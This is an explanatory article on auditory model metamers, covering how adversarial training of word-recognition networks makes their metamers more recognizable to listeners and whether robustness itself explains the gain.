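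A network trained only on AudioSet's categories did not need to preserve individual words, because "speech" would be a sufficient label for any of the reference clips. The network trained on both word recognition and AudioSet had to preserve words and also distinguish many other sounds. The researchers argued from these comparisons that training on tasks more relevant to people can improve a model, but the two-task network's final-stage metamers were still unrecognizable.

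People use their hearing for far more than two tasks, and a network trained on dozens might do better. Feather and colleagues themselves suggest that training on several tasks could encourage a network to represent the word and the speaker separately instead of discarding the speaker. If so, the reviewer would have identified a plausible cause of the mismatch. But the tested networks would still fail as models of human word recognition, because they recognize words on a different basis from people.

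### Metamers of newer speech models

All the networks in these listening tests are small and old by current standards. The laboratory also made example metamers from two public networks, DeepSpeech, which transcribes speech, and VGGish, a general sound classifier, but did not include either network in the listening experiments described here. Readers can play the examples to hear how such metamers sound, but the examples alone don't establish how many words listeners would recognize.

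As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a listening test of metamers from wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, Whisper or another audio transformer. These models differ from CochResNet50 in ways that could affect whether listeners recognize their metamers. Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT learn mostly from untranscribed recordings by filling in hidden stretches. Whisper learns from a very large collection of transcribed audio and produces whole sentences. All three use transformers, which can combine information from distant parts of a recording.

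In image networks, which provide the closest evidence, training without labels or on more data was not enough to keep late-stage metamers recognizable to people. In 2023, Feather and colleagues tested four self-supervised networks, which learn without labels, and all four were visual. Human recognition of their metamers fell at late stages and approached chance at the final ones, much as it did for networks trained with labels. Five image networks trained on larger datasets showed the same decline.

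This makes a similar failure likely for speech models, but their training differs in a way that may matter. The self-supervised image networks were trained to give similar activations to different versions of the same picture, such as two crops, which directly rewards invariance. Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT learn by filling in hidden speech, which rewards keeping detail about the surrounding sound. Their metamers might therefore remain recognizable at deeper layers, at least until the networks are trained further to recognize words.

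In *Under the Hood*, Gessinger, Shams and Carson-Berndsen tested wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper on English words and invented words after adding noise or inserting noisy or silent gaps at individual speech sounds. They also examined how the models' successive stages represent the way a speaker produces each sound. People often hear a word as complete when noise replaces one of its sounds, an effect called phonemic restoration. The noise and gap tests can show whether a network tolerates a change that people tolerate, but not whether it also recognizes words in sounds where people hear none.

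There is no obvious technical obstacle to making metamers of these models, because their main operations are differentiable and the side paths in transformer blocks rejoin at the end of each block. For a model that does not name words, researchers could check the metamers by training a classifier on its activations, as they did for the filterbank.

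## Does adversarial training make auditory metamers more recognizable?

Adversarial training usually makes auditory metamers more recognizable. For their 2023 study, Feather and colleagues trained nine adversarial versions of CochResNet50 and CochCNN9. For eight of them, listeners recognized the metamers better than those from the ordinarily trained version of the same network. The gain ranged from small to large. Late-stage metamers from every version remained much less recognizable than natural speech.

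### The training procedure

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss over the training clips as small as possible. The loss for one clip is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct word, so it is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. Adversarial training minimizes the same average, but only after an algorithm has made each clip as hard as it can within a limit:

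min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, x is a clip, y is its word, δ is the perturbation, L is the loss, and E is the average over the training clips. The perturbation size ε (epsilon) is the largest size allowed for δ, as measured by a chosen norm. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so limiting it restricts the perturbation's overall energy. The L∞ (L-infinity) norm is the largest change in any single value.

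The two-number network from the earlier sections computes a + b and outputs "yes" when the sum is greater than 2.9, so it outputs "yes" for (2, 1). With an L2 limit of 0.2, the most harmful perturbation lowers both numbers by 0.14, and the sum drops to 2.72. With an L∞ limit of 0.2, both numbers can fall by the full 0.2, and the sum drops to 2.6. The output becomes "no" in both cases. Training then changes the network until it also outputs "yes" for the perturbed input, for example by lowering the threshold. The gap between the norms grows with the number of values, which is why the L∞ limits for sounds are so much smaller than the L2 limits.

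For a deep network, nobody can find the worst perturbation exactly, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient steps. One round of training on a clip goes as follows:

1. Calculate how the loss would change with each value of the input, and move the input a small step in the direction that increases the loss.
2. If the total perturbation now exceeds ε, project it back to the limit. For L2 this means shrinking the whole perturbation, and for L∞ it means cutting back each value that has changed too much.
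3. Repeat until five steps are complete.
4. Feed the perturbed clip to the network with its original word label, and adjust the weights to reduce the loss.

Feather and colleagues set each step to half of ε, so the perturbation can reach the size limit in two steps, and the other three can change its direction to make it more harmful at the same size. The attack was untargeted, so it pushed the network away from the correct word without aiming for any particular wrong one. Each weight update needs five gradient calculations in addition to the usual one, so training takes roughly six times as much computation.

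*Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) had already described a CochResNet50 trained with this procedure on the same word task, with an L∞ limit of 0.001 and at most five steps. That work examined the network's robustness and the geometry of its activations. The 2023 study doubled the L∞ limit, added L2 limits and a second architecture, and tested the resulting metamers on listeners.

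### Waveform or cochleagram

In an auditory network with a fixed cochleagram stage, a perturbation can be added to the waveform or to the cochleagram, which the fixed stage computes from the waveform and passes to the first trained convolution. A perturbed waveform is always a playable sound, but a perturbed cochleagram may not correspond to any sound. The researchers set any negative values in the perturbed cochleagram to zero because an envelope cannot be negative.

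They used five combinations of where they applied the perturbation and how large they allowed it to be. The last column of the table shows how much weaker the perturbation is than the signal it alters.

| Place | Limit (ε) | Step size | Level relative to the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | L2, 0.5 | 0.25 | −32 dB |
| Waveform | L2, 1 | 0.5 | −26 dB |
| Waveform | L∞, 0.002 | 0.001 | −34 dB or lower |
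| Cochleagram | L2, 0.5 | 0.25 | −38 dB |
| Cochleagram | L2, 1 | 0.5 | −32 dB |

Every training clip's waveform had an L2 norm of 20, so a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1 is one twentieth as large, or 26 dB weaker. The largest perturbation within the L∞ limit changes all 40,000 values by 0.002, which gives an L2 norm of 0.002 × √40,000 = 0.4. Every perturbation within the L∞ limit is therefore also within the L2 limit of 0.5. Feather and colleagues describe these perturbations as small and unlikely to be noticeable, but they don't claim that listeners could never hear them.

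For the cochleagram, the researchers used an average norm of 40.65, so a perturbation of size 1 is about one fortieth of the signal. Relative to the signal, this is about half the size of a waveform perturbation with the same ε, but the comparison is misleading because the cochleagram compresses amplitudes. For example, making a clip 5% louder is a waveform perturbation of size 1, but after compression to the power of 0.3, the cochleagram grows by only about 1.5%, a change of 0.6.

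In quiet parts of a sound, compression has the opposite effect. If a perturbation raises an envelope from 0.1 to 0.101, the compressed value rises by about 0.0015. The same increase from 0.001 to 0.002 raises the compressed value by about 0.029, which is 19 times as much. So no single factor converts an ε for the waveform into an ε for the cochleagram. The researchers instead chose each limit to be large enough to make the network robust but small enough that it could still recognize words.

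Adversarial training on either waveforms or cochleagrams made the networks more robust. All the test attacks perturbed the waveform, using 64 steps instead of the five used in training. The networks trained on perturbed cochleagrams also resisted these attacks, although they had not been trained on perturbed waveforms.

### Results for waveform perturbations

Twenty listeners heard metamers from CochResNet50 and another 20 heard metamers from CochCNN9. Each group heard metamers from the ordinarily trained network, its adversarially trained versions and the random-perturbation controls, so the researchers could compare these networks within the same listeners.

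The main test uses two statistics, F(1,19) and partial eta squared (η²). For each listener, we can average the recognition scores over each network's stages and subtract one network's average from the other's. F is the mean of these differences divided by its standard error, then squared, so F = 9 means that the mean difference is three times as large as its standard error. Partial η² is the share of the variation that the choice of network accounts for, after removing stable differences between listeners. With 20 listeners and two networks, it equals F / (F + 19). The P values again come from shuffled labels.

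The table compares the results for each adversarially trained network with those for the ordinarily trained one, and shows the share of test clips in which each adversarial version identified the word. The ordinarily trained CochCNN9 identified the word in 66.7% of clips, and the ordinarily trained CochResNet50 did so in 86.8%.

| Network and limit | Words identified by the network | F(1,19) | Partial η² | P |
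|---|---|---|---|---|
| CochCNN9, L2, 1 | 48.1% | 210.3 | 0.92 | < 0.0001 |
| CochCNN9, L∞, 0.002 | 60.4% | 133.4 | 0.88 | < 0.0001 |
| CochResNet50, L2, 0.5 | 78.1% | 9.77 | 0.34 | 0.0067 |
| CochResNet50, L∞, 0.002 | 83.5% | 9.26 | 0.33 | 0.007 |
| CochResNet50, L2, 1 | 70.5% | 0.29 | 0.015 | 0.59 |

Four of the five adversarially trained versions had more recognizable metamers than the ordinarily trained network, but the two architectures differed greatly. Both versions of CochCNN9 improved by more than 11 standard errors. Two versions of CochResNet50 improved by about three, and the third did not measurably improve.

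F shows how reliable a gain is, and a very consistent gain of a few words could produce a high value. We can roughly estimate the size of the gains from the number of trials. Each listener in the CochResNet50 experiment gave about 64 answers per network. If every answer were as unpredictable as a coin toss, the standard error of the difference between two networks would be about 2 percentage points. On that basis, the two successful versions of CochResNet50 gained perhaps 6 points, averaged over stages, and CochCNN9 with the L2 limit gained more than 25. These are estimates from the design, not reported results, and the real standard errors may differ. The average includes metamers made at the cochleagram stage, where training cannot change anything, so the gains at some later stages must have been larger than the average.

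All five versions identified fewer words than the ordinarily trained network did, as is usual with adversarial training. Alfonso Sallo and Esmaeilpour (2020), in *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers*, found that adversarial training also reduced the accuracy of networks that classify sounds, although it helped against six types of attack. Attacks remained possible but might need larger perturbations. Because the networks became less accurate, better word recognition by the networks cannot explain why listeners found the metamers easier to recognize.

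### The version that did not improve

CochResNet50 with an L2 limit of 1 is the exception. The difference from ordinary training was about half a standard error, and shuffling the labels produced a difference at least that large 59% of the time. The same 20 listeners showed a gain for the other two versions in the same experiment, so poor equipment or attention is unlikely to be the cause. With a standard error of about 2 points, the test still cannot exclude a small effect of as much as 5 points.

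One possible explanation is that the perturbations were too strong and damaged CochResNet50. Their size limit was the largest used on the waveform, and it reduced the network's accuracy by 16 percentage points. But CochCNN9 lost almost 19 points with the same limit and had the highest F of the five, so strong perturbations are not harmful in general. A deeper network might still react to them differently.

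The test averages over stages, so gains at some stages might also have cancelled out losses at others. The pilot experiment gives some reason to suspect this, because the difference between CochResNet50 trained with the L∞ limit and with the L2 limit of 1 varied considerably from stage to stage (partial η² = 0.37 for the interaction). But it doesn't show that either network gained at some stages and lost at others relative to ordinary training.

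A third possibility is that the null result reflects chance variation in how this network was trained. The study reports one trained network for each combination of architecture and limit, but two networks trained in the same way from different random weights can end up with different invariances. The F test doesn't account for this variation, since it only estimates what would happen with other listeners. Training the same version several times would show whether the null result is typical of that limit or specific to one set of weights. The same caution applies to the two small gains for CochResNet50.

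The experiments on cochleagram perturbations provide a partial check, because they included this network again, with 20 new listeners who also heard metamers from the ordinarily trained network. The published tests for that group do not compare the two networks, but Feather and colleagues have released the listeners' data, so other researchers could make the comparison.

### Results for cochleagram perturbations

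Training on perturbed cochleagrams gave a clear gain in all four versions, with P < 0.0001 each time.

| Network and limit | Words identified by the network | F(1,19) against ordinary training | Partial η² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CochCNN9, L2, 0.5 | 57.2% | 166.3 | 0.90 |
| CochCNN9, L2, 1 | 48.0% | 145.2 | 0.88 |
| CochResNet50, L2, 0.5 | 80.4% | 102.2 | 0.84 |
| CochResNet50, L2, 1 | 71.4% | 145.1 | 0.88 |

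The change is most striking for CochResNet50. Waveform perturbations improved the recognizability of its metamers by at most three standard errors, while cochleagram perturbations improved it by 10 to 12. The network can evidently produce more recognizable metamers, so the weak waveform results must be partly due to the type of perturbation.

Feather and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in the same listeners, using a waveform-trained version with an L2 limit of 1. Cochleagram training with the same nominal limit produced more recognizable metamers for both CochResNet50 (F = 66.6, partial η² = 0.78) and CochCNN9 (F = 12.6, partial η² = 0.40). Across all four cochleagram-trained versions, this comparison gave F > 4.6 (P < 0.04, partial η² > 0.19). The advantage was large for CochResNet50 and fairly modest for CochCNN9, whose metamers had already improved a great deal with waveform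 perturbations.

The networks' accuracy suggests that cochleagram training did not do better simply because its perturbation was harsher, even though an ε of 1 means different things for the waveform and the cochleagram. CochResNet50 identified 70.5% of the words after waveform training and 71.4% after cochleagram training, while CochCNN9 identified 48.1% and 48.0%. Judged by lost accuracy, the two kinds of training were roughly equally demanding. This is only a rough measure, but a large difference in severity should have had some effect on accuracy.

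### Random perturbations of the same size

Adversarial training exposes a network to slightly altered clips, and random alterations might make its metamers just as recognizable as adversarial ones do. To test this, the researchers trained control networks with perturbations of the same size in random directions. For the L2 controls, they used random perturbations with ε = 1. For the L∞ controls, they randomly raised or lowered each value by 0.002. They drew a new perturbation for each clip in each pass through the data.

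| Adversarial version, compared with its random control | F(1,19) | Partial η² | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| CochCNN9, waveform, L2, 1 | 107.3 | 0.85 | < 0.0001 |
| CochCNN9, waveform, L∞, 0.002 | 114.6 | 0.86 | < 0.0001 |
| CochResNet50, waveform, L2, 1 | 8.6 | 0.31 | 0.0097 |
| CochResNet50, waveform, L∞, 0.002 | 4.8 | 0.20 | 0.044 |
| CochCNN9, cochleagram, L2, 1 | 157.2 | 0.89 | < 0.0001 |
| CochResNet50, cochleagram, L2, 1 | 127.4 | 0.87 | < 0.0001 |

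A figure caption in the article gives F > 145.07 for the two cochleagram comparisons, but the supplement gives 127.4. Both values are far too high for the discrepancy to matter.

Metamers from the adversarially trained version were more recognizable in all six comparisons, so noise of the same size is not enough to produce the gain. The evidence is very strong for CochCNN9 and for cochleagram training. It is weaker for CochResNet50 with waveform perturbations, where the P value of 0.044 is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. A Bonferroni correction, which multiplies P by the number of tests, would raise it to about 0.18 for the four waveform comparisons.

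The L2 result for CochResNet50 is also odd. The adversarially trained version's metamers were more recognizable than those of its random control, but not more recognizable than those of the ordinarily trained network. Random perturbations may have made the metamers slightly harder to recognize, or the ordinarily trained network's result may have fallen between the other two, which were not far apart. In either case, the advantage over the control does not establish that adversarial training improved on ordinary training for this network.

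Random perturbations are weak because they mostly point in directions that barely affect a network's output. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n input values, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. The most harmful perturbation of L2 size ε lines up with the weights and changes the score by ε‖w‖. A random perturbation of the same size typically changes it by only ε‖w‖/√n, which is 200 times less for a waveform of 40,000 values. The argument holds approximately for real networks when perturbations are small, because the network then behaves much like a weighted sum.

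The random waveform perturbation was also at least 15 dB weaker than the background sounds in most training clips. Adding it changed the task very little, and the controls identified nearly as many words as the ordinarily trained networks: 85.9% to 86.6% for CochResNet50 and 65.7% to 66.7% for CochCNN9.

The control therefore answers a narrow question well, but it leaves open whether larger random perturbations could help. That possibility is worth testing because *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* found that adding random noise to the cochleagram during training made auditory networks more robust, even when the noise was turned off at test. This finding doesn't show whether listeners would find the metamers of such networks more recognizable. The control also cannot rule out that uneven sampling of the metamers contributed to the gain.

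### What stayed unrecognizable

Cochleagrams of the metamers from adversarially trained networks looked less like noise. But many late-stage metamers remained unrecognizable, even after cochleagram training.

Metamers from the final stage improved least in practical terms. When Feather and colleagues later compared recognizability with robustness across 17 auditory networks, including the adversarially trained ones, they used metamers from the last convolutional stage of CochCNN9 and the last block of CochResNet50. They avoided the final stage because recognition there was so low overall that it could have hidden real differences between networks. Much of the benefit of adversarial training for sound must therefore lie in the stages between the early ones, whose metamers were recognizable anyway, and the final one.

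The all-or-nothing scoring partly explains the low scores. With 16 categories, as in the study's image experiments, a viewer can often choose correctly from a badly distorted picture. An adversarially trained auditory network might have preserved more of the speech than the scores reflect. The failure at the final stage would then be less severe, but it would still be a failure, because natural speech was easy to recognize under the same scoring.

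### Why perturbing the cochleagram might help more

Feather and colleagues suggest that perturbing an intermediate stage can sometimes help more than perturbing the input, but they did not test why. The explanations that follow are conjecture.

The first explanation is that the cochleagram compresses amplitude, so when the limit is on the waveform, an attack has the largest effect on the cochleagram by adding faint sound where the clip is quiet. The network may then learn mainly to disregard quiet details, while its sensitivity to changes in the louder parts, which carry much of the speech, stays the same. When the limit is on the cochleagram, a change of a given size counts the same in quiet and loud parts, so the training might cover more of the differences that matter to listeners. However, most training clips had background sounds, which weakens this explanation because they would have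 filled many of the quiet parts.

It may also matter that a cochleagram perturbation need not correspond to a sound. Small changes to a waveform can move the cochleagram in at most 40,000 of its 82,290 independent directions. An attack on the cochleagram can use all 82,290, so the trained part of the network has to withstand a wider range of perturbations. But metamers are always sounds, so robustness in directions that no sound can reach might not make them more recognizable. This makes the wider range a less convincing explanation than compression.

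Finally, the waveform attacks may have been less effective at finding the worst perturbation. Compression makes the cochleagram change very steeply where an envelope is close to zero, so a gradient calculated there poorly predicts the effect of a full step. Five steps may have been too few to correct for this. But waveform training did make the networks robust to 64-step attacks, so its perturbations cannot have been very poor.

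Researchers could separate the first two explanations by perturbing the waveform but limiting the size of the resulting change in the cochleagram. Every perturbed clip would then be a real sound, but changes to its quiet and loud parts would count toward the limit as they do in cochleagram training. If the metamers became as recognizable as those from cochleagram training, the way perturbation size is measured would be the likely cause. Otherwise, the explanation based on the additional directions of cochleagram perturbations would become more plausible.

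### Later work on sound

As of October 2026, no other laboratory appears to have repeated these listening experiments or extended them to other forms of adversarial training. The auditory evidence comes from four experiments with 20 listeners each, all using two architectures and one set of speech recordings.

The closest later work, Skrill (2025), *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal Adversarial Robustness*, uses one of the same networks. It compared how well the activations of two auditory networks, one trained ordinarily and the other trained on cochleagram perturbations with an L2 limit of 1, predicted the brain responses of 30 people to natural sounds. At first sight, the two networks did about equally well. Because the comparison measured fit to brain activity, it neither confirms nor contradicts the gain in word recognition.

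Other metamer research has moved away from hearing. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) applies the method to networks that process graphs, which are sets of linked items. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) combines several networks and draws on measures of image quality. Both cite the benefit of adversarial training reported in the 2023 study, but neither provides new evidence on whether people can recognize auditory metamers.

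A replication could reuse the trained networks, the metamers and the listeners' answers, which are all public. The most useful addition would be several independently trained copies of CochResNet50 at each waveform limit, because the published results are weakest there.

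## Does a more robust network have more recognizable metamers?

A more robust network does not reliably have more recognizable metamers. Adversarial training makes networks more robust and usually makes their metamers more recognizable, but the robustness may not cause the recognizability, because the training also changes other things, such as a network's accuracy and the input features it relies on. Feather and colleagues (2023) tested whether robustness itself was responsible. If it were, the most robust of the adversarially trained networks should have the most recognizable metamers, and networks made robust in other ways should show a similar gain. They found little support for either prediction.

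### The 17 auditory networks

The auditory comparison covers every version of CochResNet50 and CochCNN9 from the listening experiments: two trained ordinarily, nine trained adversarially and six controls trained on random perturbations.

To score robustness, Feather and colleagues attacked each network with two kinds of perturbation, one with an L2 norm limited to about 0.32 and one with an L∞ norm limited to about 0.0032. They averaged the network's accuracy under the two attacks and divided by its accuracy on unaltered clips. A network that identifies 60% of the words normally and an average of 45% under attack would therefore score 0.75. The L2 attack was weaker than the L2 perturbations used in waveform training, while the L∞ attack was somewhat stronger than the L∞ perturbations used there.

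The attacks altered only the waveform, so the robustness of all 17 networks can be compared on one scale. But four of the nine adversarially trained networks were trained to resist perturbations of the cochleagram instead. If robustness to those perturbations is what makes metamers more recognizable, a score based on waveform attacks could miss it.

Because the robustness score divides accuracy under attack by normal accuracy, a network that gave the same word for every clip would keep all of its tiny accuracy under attack and get a perfect score. None of the 17 networks was close to this, since even the least accurate identified 48% of the words, but a robustness score still means little without the network's normal accuracy.

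Feather and colleagues compared these scores with how well listeners recognized metamers from the last convolutional stage or block of each network. More robust networks tended to have more recognizable metamers (rank correlation ρ = 0.63, P = 0.004). A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put the networks in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. However, the correlation came from the overall difference between the adversarially trained networks and the rest. Among the nine adversarially trained networks, they saw no obvious relationship.

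### How pooling two groups creates a correlation

Suppose we rank four networks from lowest to highest on both measures:

| Network | Robustness rank | Recognizability rank |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary A | 1 | 2 |
| Ordinary B | 2 | 1 |
| Adversarial A | 3 | 4 |
| Adversarial B | 4 | 3 |

In each pair, the more robust network has the less recognizable metamers. Across all four, each network's two ranks differ by 1, so the squared differences add up to 4 and

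ρ = 1 − (6 × 4) / (4 × (4² − 1)) = 0.6.

The pooled correlation is positive only because both adversarial networks rank above both ordinary ones on each measure.

A similar calculation for the 17 auditory networks gives an expected correlation of 0.75 if all nine adversarially trained networks ranked above the other eight on both measures and the order within each group were random. The gap between the groups is therefore enough to explain a correlation of 0.63. The real groups probably overlapped somewhat, since one adversarially trained version of CochResNet50 had metamers no more recognizable than those of the ordinary network.

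The correlation of 0.63 therefore supports the claim that adversarial training makes metamers more recognizable, which the listening experiments had already tested more directly. It provides almost no evidence that robustness is the reason, because anything else that adversarial training changes would produce the same pattern.

### The same comparison with image networks

Feather and colleagues also tested a larger set of 26 image networks, across which the correlation between robustness and the recognizability of final-stage metamers was 0.73 (P < 0.001). They again attributed most of the correlation to the difference between adversarially trained networks and the rest.

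The group difference may explain somewhat less of the correlation for images than for sound. Only five of the 26 networks were adversarially trained, so even a perfect separation of the groups would give an expected correlation of only about 0.47. Part of the 0.73 correlation probably reflects the order of networks within the groups, most likely among the 21 without adversarial training. But people recognized the final-stage metamers of ordinary image networks at close to chance, so differences among those networks were probably small.

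A better test leaves out the ordinary networks. Feather and colleagues took 25 adversarially trained image networks from RobustBench, a public benchmark for adversarial robustness, and made metamers from the final stage of each. The networks varied widely in both robustness and metamer recognizability, so the test had a reasonable chance of detecting a strong relationship. The correlation between the two was 0.31 (P = 0.099).

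The researchers concluded that something about adversarial training makes metamers more recognizable but that "robustness per se does not drive the effect". The second claim is a little stronger than this result supports. With 25 networks, an observed correlation of 0.31 is compatible with true values from about −0.1 to 0.6, by a standard approximation. The result therefore rules out a very close relationship between robustness and recognizability, but not a moderate one.

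### Two networks made robust by other means

The second prediction is about networks that are robust without adversarial training. Feather and colleagues compared two modified versions of AlexNet, an early deep network for classifying photographs.

LowpassAlexNet smooths its activations to reduce aliasing, as the 2019 auditory networks did. VOneAlexNet starts with a block modelled on the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process images. The block's filters are fixed, and it adds random noise to their responses during training.

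Both versions were more robust than standard AlexNet to perturbations limited by the L1, L2 and L∞ norms (L1 is the sum of the absolute changes), and their robustness did not differ significantly (P > 0.1 for each norm). Yet the 20 people who viewed the metamers recognized those of LowpassAlexNet much better than those of the other version (F(1,19) = 71.7, partial η² = 0.79).

A non-significant difference doesn't prove that the two networks were equally robust, but two further attacks make this less of a worry:

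- A fooling image starts as random noise, and an attacker changes it slightly until the network assigns it to a chosen class.
- A feature adversary starts as a photograph, and an attacker changes it slightly until its activations at some stage are close to those of a different photograph.

Feather and colleagues found that both modified networks resisted these attacks better than standard AlexNet. VOneAlexNet had less recognizable metamers than LowpassAlexNet but resisted the attacks better.

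The result for feature adversaries is more surprising because, like metamers, they produce activations that match those of a natural stimulus but can look like something else to people. However, a feature adversary has to stay close to a particular photograph of something else, whereas the search for a metamer starts from noise and can end anywhere. A network can evidently have few misleading matches near natural photographs and many elsewhere.

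This comparison shows that robustness is not sufficient for recognizable metamers, at least in image networks. However, it concerns a different part of the networks than the correlations across image networks, which used only the final stage. Reducing aliasing made metamers more recognizable mainly at intermediate stages and did little at the final ones.

Nobody appears to have run an equivalent comparison with sound. The 17 networks did not include the reduced-aliasing word recognizers of 2019, nor did they include the auditory networks with noise added to the cochleagram, which would be natural counterparts to VOneAlexNet.

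### Robustness to unusual images

Networks also tend to be worse than people at recognizing images unlike those they were trained on, such as line drawings or silhouettes. Training on much larger datasets improves this ability, called out-of-distribution robustness. If recognizable metamers were just a sign of a more robust network in general, out-of-distribution robustness should also predict how recognizable a network's metamers are.

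Among the 26 image networks that Feather and colleagues tested, including several trained on large datasets, the more robust ones did not have more recognizable metamers. They measured robustness with ImageNet-C, which alters photographs with effects such as fog, blur and pixelation, and with a set of tests that Geirhos and colleagues published in 2021. The correlations with the recognizability of final-stage metamers were −0.16 (P = 0.227) and −0.17 (P = 0.215), respectively, and neither differed reliably from zero. The study has no equivalent test for sound.

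### A robust model with unrecognizable metamers

A model can be as robust as possible and still have metamers that people classify wrongly. For example, suppose a stimulus has two features, s and n, and people answer "yes" when s is positive and "no" when it is negative. In all natural stimuli, n is −1 and s is either 1 or −1. The model computes max(s, n), the larger of the two, and answers "yes" when it is positive.

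The model classifies both natural stimuli correctly. For (1, −1) it computes 1 and answers "yes", and for (−1, −1) it computes −1 and answers "no". It is also robust to changes of less than 1 in each number. After such a change, the s of the first stimulus is still positive, so the larger number is too, and both numbers in the second stimulus are still negative. Neither the model's decision nor the person's changes. No model that agrees with people could be robust to larger changes, because a change of more than 1 can turn a person's "yes" into a "no".

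But (−1, 1) also gives 1, like the natural stimulus (1, −1). The two are metamers for the model, but people answer "no" to one and "yes" to the other. Robustness does not rule this out because (−1, 1) is far from both natural stimuli, differing from the nearer one, (−1, −1), by 2 in n.

A second model that computes only s has the same accuracy and is robust to the same changes, but people accept every one of its metamers for (1, −1), since all of them have s = 1. Adversarial training would not favor either model, because their training losses are identical. For any allowed perturbation size up to 1, the worst perturbation lowers the score of (1, −1) to the same value in both models, and raises the score of (−1, −1) to the same value in both.

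The usual search would easily find the bad metamers. Suppose it starts from faint noise, with s and n equally likely to be slightly positive or slightly negative. Gradient descent then changes only the larger number, because the smaller one has no effect on the result. If n is larger, it rises to 1 and s stays where it was. On average, s is negative and smaller than n in three out of eight starts, and people would answer "no" to every metamer those starts produce.

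The problem arises because n never varies in natural stimuli, so nothing in training penalizes a model for responding to it. Real networks have tens of thousands of input values, so they could have many features like n. The example shows only that the robustness test, applied near natural stimuli, can miss such features. It does not show how common they are, or why adversarial training seems to remove some of them in practice.

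### Excessive invariance

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) described the same mismatch in machine learning before the auditory studies. It explained that a classifier can be too sensitive to changes that do not matter for the task, which leads to ordinary adversarial examples, or too invariant to changes that do matter. The paper calls a stimulus that exploits the second weakness, such as an unrecognizable metamer, an invariance-based adversarial example.

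To find such stimuli, they built an image network that can run backwards, so that each set of final activations corresponds to exactly one image. The network classifies images using only 1,000 of these activations, the class scores. Jacobsen and colleagues combined the class scores from one photograph with the remaining activations from another, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked much like the second photograph but had exactly the class scores of the first. They called these images logit metamers, because class scores are also known as logits. A gradient search gave similar results for an ordinary ResNet, so the effect was not limited to reversible networks.

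They blamed the standard training loss, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using everything in the image that is relevant to it. In one demonstration, they added a single pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, and the pixel's position revealed the digit. An ordinary network made no errors on these training images, but it got 73.8% of test images wrong when the pixel was removed, a change people would hardly notice.

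#### Can robustness make the problem worse?

In a follow-up, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) argued that training for robustness within a fixed perturbation size can increase excessive invariance. In the extreme case, a classifier that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly robust and completely invariant.

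The two-feature example shows how this can happen in a less extreme case. Suppose we require the model's output for (1, −1) to stay "yes" under any change smaller than 1.5. The model must then output "yes" for (−0.4, −1), although people answer "no". The requirement has created an invariance that people lack, because the permitted changes are large enough to alter the correct answer.

Jacobsen and colleagues tested their claim on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They altered 100 digits to resemble a different digit, using two limits on the change, and showed the results to 40 people. People saw a different digit in 55% of the images when the limit was on the number of pixels changed, and in 21% when each pixel could change by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then gave the images that people saw as a different digit to one ordinary network and several robust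 ones, and counted how often each network agreed with people about the new digit.

The results are more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. For the second kind of alteration, almost every network, including the ordinary one, agreed with people on none of the images, so the test could not show that robustness reduced agreement. For the first kind, the ordinary network agreed with people on 54% of the images, and a network designed to resist changes to a few pixels agreed on only 38%. That difference supports the claim but amounts to about nine images. Another robust model scored 58%, slightly above the ordinary network. The lowest score, 27%, came from an adversarially trained network, but the alterations were larger than those it was trained to resist.

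The paper therefore shows, mainly through constructed examples, that robustness can produce excessive invariance, but it gives only modest evidence that this happened in trained networks. In the auditory results, by contrast, adversarial training usually made metamers more recognizable. The two findings are compatible because the perturbations used in auditory training were probably too faint to change which word a listener heard, whereas the MNIST limits allowed changes that turned one digit into another.

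### What the auditory comparison can exclude

The nine adversarially trained networks show no obvious relationship between robustness and metamer recognizability, but this is weak evidence that there isn't one, because the sample is so small. With nine networks, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be significant at the usual threshold. If the true correlation were 0.5, a test on nine networks would detect it only about a quarter of the time.

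The nine networks are also hard to compare directly. Five are versions of CochResNet50 and four are versions of CochCNN9, and the researchers measured recognizability at a different stage in each architecture. Four different groups of listeners heard the metamers. Differences between the architectures or the groups could hide a real relationship between robustness and recognizability, or create a false one.

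Only one robust version of CochResNet50 failed to produce more recognizable metamers. It is evidence against a simple rule that any substantial gain in robustness makes metamers clearly more recognizable, but it is a single trained network.

A stronger test would increase the perturbation size gradually within one architecture and play all the metamers to the same listeners. If robustness itself matters, recognizability should rise with it, at least until the perturbations are large enough to change the word. Without that experiment, the case against robustness as the explanation rests mainly on results from image networks and on the logical point that a robust model can still have unrecognizable metamers.

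## Why do metamers become unrecognizable, and what does adversarial training change?

Late-stage metamers seem to become unrecognizable largely because each network has invariances that neither people nor other networks share. When Feather and colleagues gave each auditory network's metamers to the other networks, those networks failed to recognize much the same metamers as listeners did. Adversarial training made the metamers easier for both listeners and other networks to recognize, which suggests that it removes some of these invariances.

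### How two accurate networks can disagree

Suppose a stimulus consists of three numbers, a, b and c. In natural stimuli, a is either 0 or 2, while b and c are always 0. People perceive only a and answer "yes" when it is greater than 1. One network computes a + b, another computes a + c, and each answers "yes" when its sum is greater than 1. Both networks agree with people on every natural stimulus.

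The first network computes 2 for both the reference (2, 0, 0) and the stimulus (0, 2, 0), so the stimulus is a metamer of the reference for that network. The second network computes 0 for this metamer and outputs "no", as a person does. The first network's use of b as a substitute for a is an idiosyncratic invariance. If both networks had computed a + b, the second would also have accepted the metamer, and only the person would have rejected it.

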